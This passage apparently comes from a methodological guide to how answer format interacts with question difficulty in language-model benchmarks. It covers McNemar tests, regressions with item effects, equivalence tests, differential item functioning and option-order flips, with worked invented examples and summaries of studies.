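WiCkeD keeps the questions and replaces one randomly chosen option in each with "none of the above", much as Raman and colleagues did. A trained classifier first identifies questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. WiCkeD does not change these questions, because removing the best option would still leave a reasonable answer. They make up about 20% of MMLU and its variants.

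Across 18 open models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was on average 12.1 points lower on the altered questions than on the originals. The drop ranged from about 7 points for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to 19.7 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which trailed Llama-3.1-70B by 2 points on the original questions and by 12 on the altered ones.

WiCkeD replaces a randomly chosen option with "none of the above". The number of options stays the same, so a random guess is as likely to be right as before, but the model must also notice when the correct answer is missing. Qwen2.5-7B kept 73% of its score, about what a model would keep on four-option questions if it never chose "none of the above".

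How well a model handles this task depends heavily on its training. When models reasoned before answering on MMLU and its variants, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points, the instruction-tuned version lost only 1.7, and GPT-4o lost 3.9. The two Qwen versions probably know much the same facts, so the difference between them is better explained by how they handle the new option.

Ivanov's 2025 study made two other changes, asking questions in pairs and adding answer options. The added options work as they do in MMLU-Pro. Pairing can lower scores through arithmetic alone. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model with 90% accuracy on single questions should get about 81% of random pairs right (0.9 × 0.9). A score well below 81% would suggest that handling two questions at once adds difficulty.

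| Change | Tests more knowledge? | Reduces guessing? | Adds a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | Yes | No | No |
| Ten options instead of four (MMLU-Pro, similar to Ivanov) | Only if the new distractors are good | Yes, from 25% to 10% | No |
| "None of the above" (WiCkeD) | Very little | No | Yes, noticing a missing answer |
| Paired questions (Ivanov) | No | Yes, from 25% to about 6% if both must be right | Possibly, keeping two questions apart |

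Making the questions harder is the only change that clearly suits a difficulty tier. The other changes are better treated as additional formats, which the evaluator can apply to every tier to keep their effects separate from the effect of difficulty.

### The set-up still matters for the strongest models

The same problem affects tests with no answer options. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the model has to discover by trial and error. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted set-up and 49.8% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard set-up, 81.2%, so the leading model depends on which results are compared.

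The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the standard set-up, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapted one, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, which left almost no room for more reasoning to help.

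OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed over the set-up when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official one, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, while ARC Prize defended standard conditions as necessary for fair comparisons. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, and the adapted one is better for predicting what a customer could achieve with the provider's tools. ARC Prize now reports results from both, clearly labelled.

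### A two-format check

An evaluator can find out how far a set of difficulty labels depends on format by estimating them twice:

1. Choose two formats with different weaknesses, such as lettered options averaged over all rotations and free response.
2. Run the same panel of models in both formats, leaving out the models under test. Every panel model should do clearly better than chance in both.
3. Rank the items by difficulty within each format and compare the rankings.
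4. Divide each ranking into tiers of the same size and count the items that change tier.
5. Set those items aside and examine them separately.

The check uses ranks because formats differ in overall difficulty. If free response lowered every item's success rate by 20 points, fixed cutoffs would move many items into a harder tier even though their order did not change.

Suppose 300 items give these results:

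| | Easy in free response | Medium in free response | Hard in free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy with lettered options | 74 | 20 | 6 |
| Medium with lettered options | 20 | 58 | 22 |
| Hard with lettered options | 6 | 22 | 72 |

Here 204 items keep their tier and 96 change. Some would change even if format had no effect, because the estimates are noisy, so the evaluator needs a baseline. One way to get it is to estimate difficulty from two of the four rotations of the lettered options, then again from the other two. If 60 items change tier between these estimates, most of the 96 changes could be noise. The 12 items that move between easy and hard are the most likely to depend on format, so the evaluator should read them first.

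The direction of the change suggests what to look for:

| Where the item is hard | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| In both formats | Difficult content, or a wrong answer key |
| Only with lettered options | A tempting distractor, or replies that the program can't read |
| Only with scored completions | Options that need comparing, or a correct option with unusual wording |
| Only in free response | Options that give away the answer, or a grader that rejects correct replies |

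Setting items aside shrinks the tiers. In this example, 72 of the hard tier's 100 items remain, so an evaluator who needs 270 hard items should start with about 375.

It also removes some of the items most sensitive to format, which can make the format effect in the remaining tiers look too small. The evaluator should still run the tested models on these items, report those results separately, and check whether the main result changes when the items are returned to their original tiers.

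## Analysing difficulty and format together

The evaluator must test whether the format changes accuracy within each tier, and whether that change differs between tiers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,200 four-option questions, 400 in each of three tiers, once in format A and once in format B. Both formats label the options with letters, and each letter is the correct answer to a quarter of the questions in every tier.

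| Tier | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Right in both | Right only in A | Right only in B | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 97% | 386 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium | 80% | 75% | 280 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Hard | 50% | 40% | 110 | 90 | 50 | 150 |

### Testing the effect within each tier

Items that the model got right twice or wrong twice have no bearing on which format is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the items whose result changed. If the formats were equally good, a changed item would be as likely to be right only in A as right only in B, like a coin toss. With b items right only in A and c items right only in B, the test statistic is

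χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

For the medium tier this is 20²/60, or 6.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. For the hard tier it is 40²/140, or 11.4, with a p-value of about 0.0007. The formula is unreliable when few items change, so Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, switches to an exact calculation below 25 changed items. The easy tier has only eight, split 6 to 2, so its exact p-value is the chance of a split at least that uneven in eight coin tosses, which is 74/256, or 0.29.

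The evaluator should also report the size of each effect and its uncertainty. The effect is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of items in the tier, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

| Tier | Points lost in B | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.7 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Medium | 5 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 8.8 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 10 | 2.9 | 4.3 to 15.7 | 0.0007 |

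Pairing the answers reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 1.9 and the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, compared with treating the two medium-tier scores as coming from separate sets of items. For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-level differences when comparing two models.

The format may still affect the easy tier, despite the p-value of 0.29. With eight changed items, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if all eight changed in the same direction. The interval also includes a loss of 2.4 points, which would more than double a 2% error rate.

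It is also unclear whether the format caused the eight changes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its results changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, changed 2.4% to 2.8% of results. The easy tier's rate of 2% falls between these figures.

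Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that are unlikely to change, because they take compute without helping the test. In their ten slightly randomised runs on MMLU-Pro, the result never changed on 5,604 of 12,032 questions. Their advice is good for detecting whether a compressed model has got worse, but it would spoil a tiered test. Dropping the 260 unchanged hard items would raise a 10-point effect to 29 points without altering McNemar's statistic. Dropping the unchanged easy items would remove nearly the whole easy tier, even though their stability is part of the result.

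### Testing whether the effect depends on difficulty

Comparing p-values doesn't test the difference between two effects, so it would be an error to conclude that format matters only on medium and hard items because only the easy tier's p-value is above 0.05. The medium effect is 4 points larger than the easy one. Because the tiers contain different items, the standard error of that difference is √(1.9² + 0.7²), or about 2 points, and its p-value is 0.051. The difference just misses the usual threshold, even though the medium effect is clearly significant and the easy effect clearly isn't. Scientifically Sound's *Confused interactions* (2019) discusses an audit that found papers in leading journals comparing p-values in this way.

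The hard effect exceeds the easy one by 9 points, with a standard error of 3. The 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 14.9 points and the p-value is about 0.003, which is good evidence that format B costs more points on hard items. It is much weaker evidence that the format disturbs the model more on hard items, because the same disturbance costs fewer points near the ceiling. Other ways of measuring the loss rank the tiers differently:

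| Measure of the loss | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Log-odds | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Increase in the number of errors | 50% | 25% | 20% |

In log-odds, the estimated effects on easy and hard items are almost identical, with a difference of −0.01. But the evaluator can't claim that the true effects are equal, because the easy tier has so few errors that the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.63 to 0.61. The true effect on hard items could be much larger or smaller than on easy ones.

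The same problem arises in psychology, where Geoff Loftus argued in 1978 that a change of scale can always remove an interaction unless the effects cross over. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits his argument and illustrates it with a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

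In the invented experiment, format A is better in every tier and the easier tiers score higher in both formats, so the format effects are equal on some scale. If format B had raised accuracy on easy items and lowered it on hard ones, no rescaling could have made the effects equal, and the evaluator could say much more confidently that the effect of format depends on difficulty.

An interaction on just one scale is not surprising. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. The evaluator should therefore choose the main scale before seeing the results, according to the question:

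- Points suit someone who has to use format B and wants to know how many more answers will be wrong.
- Log-odds suit a claim about the model, for example that it relies more on the format when questions are hard.
- The increase in errors suits someone who depends on the model being right nearly every time, since an error rate that rises from 2% to 3% means half as many failures again.

### A regression with continuous difficulty

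Tiers treat all 400 hard items as equally hard. A regression can use each item's own difficulty instead:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × format + β₂ × difficulty + β₃ × format × difficulty + uᵢ

Format is 0 for A and 1 for B. Difficulty comes from the panel of other models, on a scale where the average item is 0. β₁ is the format effect on an item of average difficulty, and β₃ is the change in that effect per unit of difficulty. If β₁ is −0.6 and β₃ is −0.2, format B lowers the log-odds by 0.4 on an item one unit easier than average and by 0.8 on an item one unit harder.

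The last term, uᵢ, allows item i to be easier or harder than is typical for its difficulty label, and the item's two answers share it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) includes the same kind of term when relating features of a model's reasoning to its accuracy. In R, the lme4 package fits this regression with `glmer(correct ~ format * difficulty + (1 | item), family = binomial)`.

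A regression without a term for each question loses the precision gained by testing models on the same questions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. A regression with a term for each subject but none for each question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question term lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests.

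The item effects should follow a normal distribution, as the R formula assumes. With only two answers per item, an ordinary logistic regression that gives each item its own free parameter doubles the estimated format effect. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by using only the changed items, and its estimate within a tier is log(b/c).

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports the ratio b/c as an odds ratio when comparing prompts. In the invented experiment it is 3.0, 2.0 and 1.8 from easy to hard, or 1.10, 0.69 and 0.59 in log-odds. These log-odds are all larger than the tier-level effects of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.41 because they describe the shift on a given item, and items that are almost certain to be right or wrong barely change the tier's accuracy. Coefficients from the regression with item effects also describe single items, so they aren't comparable with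 log-odds calculated from tier accuracies. The easy tier's ratio of 3.0 is based on only eight changed items, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 15.

As *Non-significant p-values?* explains, the format can lower scores by different numbers of points at different difficulties even if β₃ is zero. To estimate the effect in points, the evaluator can use the fitted model to predict each item's chance of success in both formats, then average the differences at each difficulty level.

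The regression also assumes that the format effect changes linearly with difficulty. The tier-level log-odds dip in the middle, and a straight line through them would be nearly flat. Plotting the effect by tier is a simple way to check this, and adding squared difficulty and its product with format to the regression allows for a curve. Errors in the difficulty labels usually pull β₃ towards zero, so a flat line from a small panel is weak evidence that the format effect doesn't depend on difficulty.

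### Bootstrapping and repeated runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, which is useful for measures that have no convenient formula, such as the difference in flip rates between tiers:

1. Draw 400 items at random from each tier with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all of an item's answers together, including both formats and every option order.
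3. Recalculate the effects in each tier and the differences between tiers.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Hanna and Feng used 10,000 such samples to compute intervals for flip rates and RStd. Adding 0.5 to the counts of right and wrong answers helps when computing log-odds, because an occasional sample may contain no errors in the easy tier.

The unit to resample depends on which answers are related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent. If several items share a reading passage, the evaluator should resample whole passages. If the claim is about models in general, the evaluator needs to resample models, as Ok and colleagues did when they compared conditions across their 41 models.

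If an evaluator runs 400 items five times in each format, the 2,000 results per format are not independent, so the evaluator should average each item's runs before comparing formats. An item with four right answers out of five in format A and three in format B then has a difference of 0.2. McNemar's test does not apply to these averages, but a permutation test does. It randomly swaps the two formats' averages within each item, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the mean difference across items is at least as large as the observed one.

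More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If each accounts for half the variance of the hard tier's effect, five runs would cut the standard error from 2.9 points to about 2.3, but even unlimited runs would leave it at about 2.1. After a few runs, adding new questions is a better use of the budget.

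### Allowing for guesses

If the model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows is (accuracy − 25%) / 75%. Applying this to both formats changes the comparison:

| Tier | Known in A | Known in B | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.3% | 96.0% | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 73.3% | 66.7% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Hard | 33.3% | 20.0% | 13.3 | 0.69 |

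The format effect on easy items, measured in log-odds, hardly changes, but the effect on hard items grows from 0.41 to 0.69. Format now appears to have a larger effect on hard items, though the difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.37 and could easily be due to chance. In a regression, the equivalent step is to include the 25% guessing floor.

The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among all the options. A model that rules out two of four options and then guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the correction is too small. The score expected from guessing also differs between formats when one of them is free response. If format B had no options, the hard tier's 40% would need no correction and should be compared with the corrected 33% in format A. The apparent loss of 10 points would become a gain of nearly 7. The evaluator should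 report the results with and without the correction, and treat any conclusion that depends on the correction as tentative.

### Testing many effects at once

An evaluator who tests ten models for a format effect in each of three difficulty tiers runs 30 tests. If no effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 79%. Mandujano Reyes simulated a smaller case, with six comparisons among four equally good models. At least one comparison was falsely significant in 19% of the simulations, and in about 4% after a standard correction.

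Holm's method is a good default. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. The hard and medium tiers both pass. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0017. The hard tier's 0.0007 would still pass, but the medium tier's 0.01 would normally fail.

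The correction has to cover every comparison, including those the evaluator doesn't report. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairs. Naming one main test in advance, such as the difference between the hard and easy effects, avoids much of this loss of statistical power.

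### Showing that a model is stable

A claim that the format doesn't matter needs an equivalence test, because a large p-value may only mean that the sample was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin the evaluator declared in advance. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

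For the easy tier, the 90% interval is −0.2 to 2.2 points. The model's performance in the two formats is therefore equivalent at a margin of 3 points, but not at 2. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a pass or fail. Here that margin would be 2.2 points, and readers could compare it with their own standard.

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points between the languages. Four models showed significant differences under McNemar's test, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points and all four models passed. With a 10-point margin, the invented model would also count as stable on medium items, where its 90% interval is 1.8 to 8.2 points. Many users would disagree, so the choice of margin needs to be justified.

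Claims of equivalence are common but rarely tested. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they still differed in which items they got right. An equivalence test on accuracy therefore doesn't establish that individual answers are stable, so the evaluator should also report the share of items that changed.

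If the formats truly have equal accuracy, the number of items needed for 80% power is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²,

where d is the share of items whose result changes and m is the margin. With 2% changing and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 430 items. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives about 310, but the power is then only about 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed. If format B really costs 1 point, the effect is closer to the margin and the test needs more than 1,200 items.

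Near the ceiling, an equivalence test can pass even when the format has a real effect. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* found that equivalence tests supported equivalence at both ends of the scale, where a real difference between groups had shrunk towards zero. The easy tier has the same problem. In the earlier example, a 0.5 shift in log-odds lowered the accuracy of a model at 98% by only 1.3 points, well inside a 3-point margin. Measured in log-odds, the easy tier's 90% interval is −0.07 to 0.90, so the tier fails the equivalence test at a margin of 0.5. The evaluator can say that format B lowers accuracy by only a few points on easy items, but not that the model is insensitive to it.

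### Items that react unusually to a format

An average effect of 10 points could come from a small shift on every hard item or a large shift on a few. Psychometricians look for such items by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of answering it correctly (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, 2025). For example, a mathematics problem about cricket scores may be harder for students who don't know the game than for equally able students who do.

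For answer formats, the respondents are a panel of models, and the two groups are their answers in format A and their answers in format B. One format may be harder overall, but an item shows DIF only if its difficulty shifts by more or less than that overall change.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applied this idea to translated benchmarks, and its method carries over to formats:

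1. Estimate every item's difficulty separately in each format.
2. Choose anchor items whose difficulty appears stable, and use their average shift as the general effect of the format. The language study used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages.
3. Subtract the anchors' average shift from each remaining item's shift.
4. Divide the result by its standard error to get a p-value for each item.
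5. Correct for the number of items with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

Suppose an item's difficulty rises from −0.2 in format A to 0.9 in format B, while the anchor items' difficulties rise by 0.4 on average. The item's own shift is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. A model with ability 0.5 has a 67% chance of answering the item correctly in format A. The general effect alone would lower that to 57%, but the chance in format B is 40%.

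This calls for a large panel. With about 100 models, as in the language study, an item that half of them answer correctly must shift by roughly 0.55 in log-odds to stand out from random error, even before correcting for multiple tests. With 12 models, the shift must be about 1.6. Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* reports a shift of 76.61 in log-odds for one exam question, which would multiply the odds by more than 10^33. Most likely, nearly everyone in one group gave the same result, so the estimate had no upper limit.

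If the evaluator picks as anchors the items that moved least between formats A and B and then tests the other items on the same data, chance will make those items look more unusual than they are. It is safer to choose the anchors with one half of the panel and test the remaining items with the other half.

DIF can also change how the evaluator interprets an interaction. If most flagged items are in the hard tier and have long options, option length may explain the larger effect in that tier better than difficulty does.

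### Particular models on particular items

A DIF test assumes that an item's shift is the same for every model of equal ability, or at least follows a pattern across abilities. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, allow each model to have its own strengths and weaknesses. They use a latent space item response model, which places models and items on a two-dimensional map:

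log-odds of a right answer = θₘ + eᵢ − distance between model m and item i,

where θₘ is the model's overall performance and eᵢ is how easy the item is. A model is more likely to answer items near it correctly than items of the same easiness further away. Items end up close together when the same models tend to do unusually well or badly on them.

They fitted this to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. Within a task, items often sat close to others with the same correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that an item's ten nearest neighbours always share its answer, yes-or-no items scored 0.96 and lettered items 0.37. The raw results for Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, show why:

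| Model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma's scores of 49% and 51% could reflect similar ability, or one model always choosing one answer and the other always choosing the opposite. This is also a problem for difficulty labels, because a panel with equal numbers of these two kinds of single-answer model would give every item a 50% success rate, regardless of its content.

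To see whether the format was responsible, Luo and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks. They gave the models the same lettered prompt and took the answer either from the probabilities of the letters or from those of the options' full text. Clustering by correct answer was 0.06 higher when they used the letters, or 0.09 higher with the weakest model included. Printing the letters in the prompt did not increase it. How the evaluator reads the answer therefore seems to matter more than what the prompt contains, although Luo and colleagues did not correct for option length.

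They then added a term to the BBH analysis for how well each model does when a particular answer is correct. A fine-tuned Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered almost the same number of items correctly (3,253 and 3,239). Phi alone was right on 1,086 items and DeepSeek alone on 1,072, so the models differ on 37% of the benchmark even though McNemar's statistic is only 0.09. Leaving the new term out of the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

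Treating the adjusted ranking as the true one would be a mistake. In the smaller experiment, which covered 17 models, a similar adjustment to the letter-based scores reduced the correlation between their ranking and the one from full-text scoring without letters, from 0.98 to 0.88. The adjustment may remove real ability along with letter preference, since questions with different answers can also differ in content. The method is more convincing as a way to find patterns that a tier average hides. On a separate set of 100 models, the map improved predictions of held-out results, even after allowing for the task and the correct answer.

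Most evaluators don't have results from hundreds of models, but they can look for the same pattern by hand. Suppose that in the invented hard tier, the correct answer is option D for 60 of the 90 items the model gets right only in format A, and option A for 40 of the 50 it gets right only in format B. Much of the change would then look like a shift from favouring option D to favouring option A. The evaluator should rerun both formats in all rotations before attributing the 10-point loss to difficulty.

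## What has been found on easy and hard questions

In nearly all the studies that allow a comparison, changing the format changes models' answers more often on hard questions than on easy ones. It is less clear whether this difference is larger than the models' higher error rate on hard questions would predict. The best evidence suggests that reordering the options changes an answer mainly when the model's top two options are nearly tied, which can also happen on easy questions.

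### ARC-Challenge and MMLU

Hanna and Feng ran the same four models on the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge and on their sample of 1,140 MMLU questions. MMLU was harder for every model and produced roughly two to three times as many flips. The "share of cap" columns are a rough calculation, not published figures. They show each flip rate divided by the flip cap. For questions with four options, the cap is four times the error rate, up to 100%.

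| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC share of cap | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.36 | 81.8% | 20.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.38 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.33 | 74.3% | 31.2% | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 30.0% | 0.33 | 59.1% | 54.7% | 0.55 |

GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate more than tripled from ARC-Challenge to MMLU, but the cap on that rate more than quadrupled, from 16.7% to 72.6%. Flips clearly rose as a share of the cap only for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other three models, the flip rate rose no more than in proportion to the cap, which is higher on MMLU because there is more room for error.

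These shares are approximate because the accuracies come from the original option order, while the cap is based on the average accuracy over all four rotations. GPT-4.1 mini made only 49 errors on ARC-Challenge, so its share there could easily be off by several hundredths. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no readable answer to 35 of the MMLU questions, and the table counts these as wrong. Leaving them out would raise its MMLU share to about 0.44.

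Even Llama's rise depends on the cap, which cuts four times its MMLU error rate from 164% to 100%. On both benchmarks, Llama had about one flipping question for every three wrong answers, which is consistent with flips increasing in proportion to errors. Someone using the model on hard questions will still see more flips, but they aren't evidence that the model relies more on option order than its error rate would suggest.

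The two benchmarks also differ in ways other than difficulty. ARC-Challenge contains only school science questions, while MMLU also covers subjects such as law and history. Options such as "all of the above", which can change meaning when they move, appear in 78 MMLU questions but only 15 in ARC-Challenge. Those 78 questions can't explain the whole difference in flip rates, because even if GPT-4.1 mini flipped on all of them, it would still have flipped on about 14% of the rest. Differences in subject and wording are harder to rule out as causes.

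*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) measured how much of a model's average accuracy remained when it had to answer correctly in every order tested. That share fell as the number of options grew. A harder benchmark with more options, such as the ten-option MMLU-Pro, could therefore show more order sensitivity even if the difficulty of its questions had no effect.

### Accuracy and flips across 41 models

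Ok and colleagues provide broader evidence that the cap isn't the whole explanation. The correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95 overall. Where the cap set no limit, it was −0.88 on four-option tests and −0.98 across 20 models on the ten-option MMLU-Pro.

They also calculated flips as a share of the cap. On four-option tests with accuracy above 75%, this share had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy (interval −0.15 to 0.22). More accurate models therefore flipped on fewer items, but on about the same share of the cap. This agrees with Hanna and Feng's results, in which the share barely changed until Llama's accuracy fell well below 75%.

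But the −0.88 correlation doesn't show that difficulty affects flip rates beyond its effect on errors. If every model flipped on one item for every three wrong answers, flip rates would still fall as accuracy rose, with or without a cap. Ok and colleagues also leave open the possibility that correctness affects flips in other ways.

Some of the correlation could arise because flip rate and accuracy are calculated from the same answers. To check this, the researchers calculated flip rate from four-fifths of the items and accuracy from the remaining fifth, and the correlation was still −0.94. They also compared each model's flip rate on one benchmark with its average accuracy on five others. Within a benchmark, this correlation averaged −0.89. Differences in subject or wording between benchmarks can't explain this result, because every model answered the same questions within each benchmark.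 It shows that more capable models are more stable on a given set of questions, which is related to but different from one model being more stable on easier questions.

### Why close options matter more than difficulty

A small preference for one letter can change a model's answer only if the top two options have similar scores. Suppose a model multiplies the score of whichever option is at A by 1.5. If its two leading options would otherwise score 0.50 and 0.40, placing the second at A raises its score to 0.60, and the model chooses it. If they would otherwise score 0.90 and 0.08, the second reaches only 0.12 and the answer stays the same. This holds whether the leading option is right or wrong, so a small letter preference doesn't change a confident mistake either.

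Ok and colleagues tested this by measuring the gap between each model's two most probable letters in the original option order. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen flipping item had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one. A chance of 50% would mean that the gap is useless for predicting flips. These are the typical results on tests with at least four options:

| Items compared | Chance that the flipping item has the smaller gap |
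|---|---|
| All items | 87% |
| All items, counting flips only among the other orders | 82% |
| The same, but only items of similar difficulty for other models | 75% |
| Items the model got wrong in every order | 76% |

The second row uses separate answers to measure the gap and the flip. The third row is the closest to a comparison within a difficulty tier, because it groups items by how many of the other models answered them correctly and by whether the tested model was right in the original order. Difficulty and correctness account for some of the link between close options and flips, but most of the link remains after this grouping.

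The model never answered the items in the last row correctly, but it tended to switch between wrong answers when its two leading options were close and to keep the same wrong answer when they were far apart. The gap between the options is therefore not just another measure of accuracy.

A hard tier can therefore contain many confident mistakes that don't flip, while an easy tier can contain uncertain answers that do. With an open model, the evaluator can record the gap for each item and check whether it explains a difference between tiers. However, Ok and colleagues did not establish that uncertainty causes flips.

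Difficulty seems to be connected to how close the answer options are. Paquin and Jain found that MMLU questions were harder when at least one distractor closely resembled the correct answer, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of short texts. Questions were easier when the correct answer resembled the question more than the distractors did. The connection is weak, since eight such features of the options together explained only about 7% of the variation in difficulty. A text comparison may also miss what makes two options close for a particular model.

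*Maya a1* (2026) links flips to errors within one set of questions. It tested a decision model, which chooses among options without writing its answer one token at a time. The base version averaged 41.6% accuracy on the 245 items that flipped and 78.6% on the rest. A later version flipped on 68 items, with 43.7% accuracy on those and 89.6% on the rest.

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an item whose answer flips must be wrong in at least one order. With three options shown in three orders, each option in a different position each time, the model can get such an item right in at most two orders, or 67%. But its accuracy on these items was 41.6%, well below that limit, so most of them were probably hard for it.

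### Misleading hints on easy and hard questions

For each model in their audit of misleading hints, Ravikiran and Vohra grouped the questions by difficulty, based on how well the other three models answered them. Each hint attributed a wrong answer to an expert, most people, another AI assistant or a student, as in "A subject expert chose option C". The main measure is the share of questions on which a model switched to the option named in the hint, counting only questions it answered correctly without a hint.

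| Tier | English | Four Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.6% (5.0–8.3%) | 16.1% (14.5–17.8%) |
| Hard | 27.8% (13.9–41.7%) | 44.8% (38.9–50.8%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The model first answered every counted question correctly, so it had equal room to get worse in both tiers, and a ceiling effect can't explain the rise. The rise also remains when measured in odds. The odds of following the hint were about five times as high on hard questions as on easy ones in English, and about four times as high in the other languages.

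Lucky guesses may explain some of the hard-tier rate. None of the other three models got the hard items right, so the tested model may have guessed correctly and might not repeat that answer even without a hint. The audit included a prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint, but Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often that prompt led models to the same wrong option. A model guessing again at random among ten options would choose the option named in the hint 10% of the time. The English hard-tier rate is well above this, so random guessing probably isn't the full explanation, although some wrong options attract more guesses than others.

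Following a hint can also be reasonable, since a model that isn't sure of its answer has some reason to defer to an expert. Models followed the expert hint 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the majority hint. An option's letter or position gives no such reason, so sensitivity to option order could rise less with difficulty than hint-following does.

The audit also shows why tiers within one benchmark are more informative than comparisons between benchmarks. The English questions came from MMLU-Pro and the Indian-language questions from IndicMMLU-Pro, which are not translations of the same questions. Without hints, models scored 62% on the English questions and 48% on the Indian-language ones. They followed hints more often in the Indian languages, and dividing the questions by difficulty did not remove the gap, which was 9.5 points in the easy tier and 17.1 in the hard one. Difficulty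 could still explain some of it, because with only three other models the tiers were too coarse to match difficulty closely.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

A study can make the same questions easier by using a stronger model or letting the model reason first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did both on MMLU. They placed every correct answer at A, then at B, then at C, then at D, and subtracted the lowest of the four accuracies from the highest.

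| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 points | 3.4 points |
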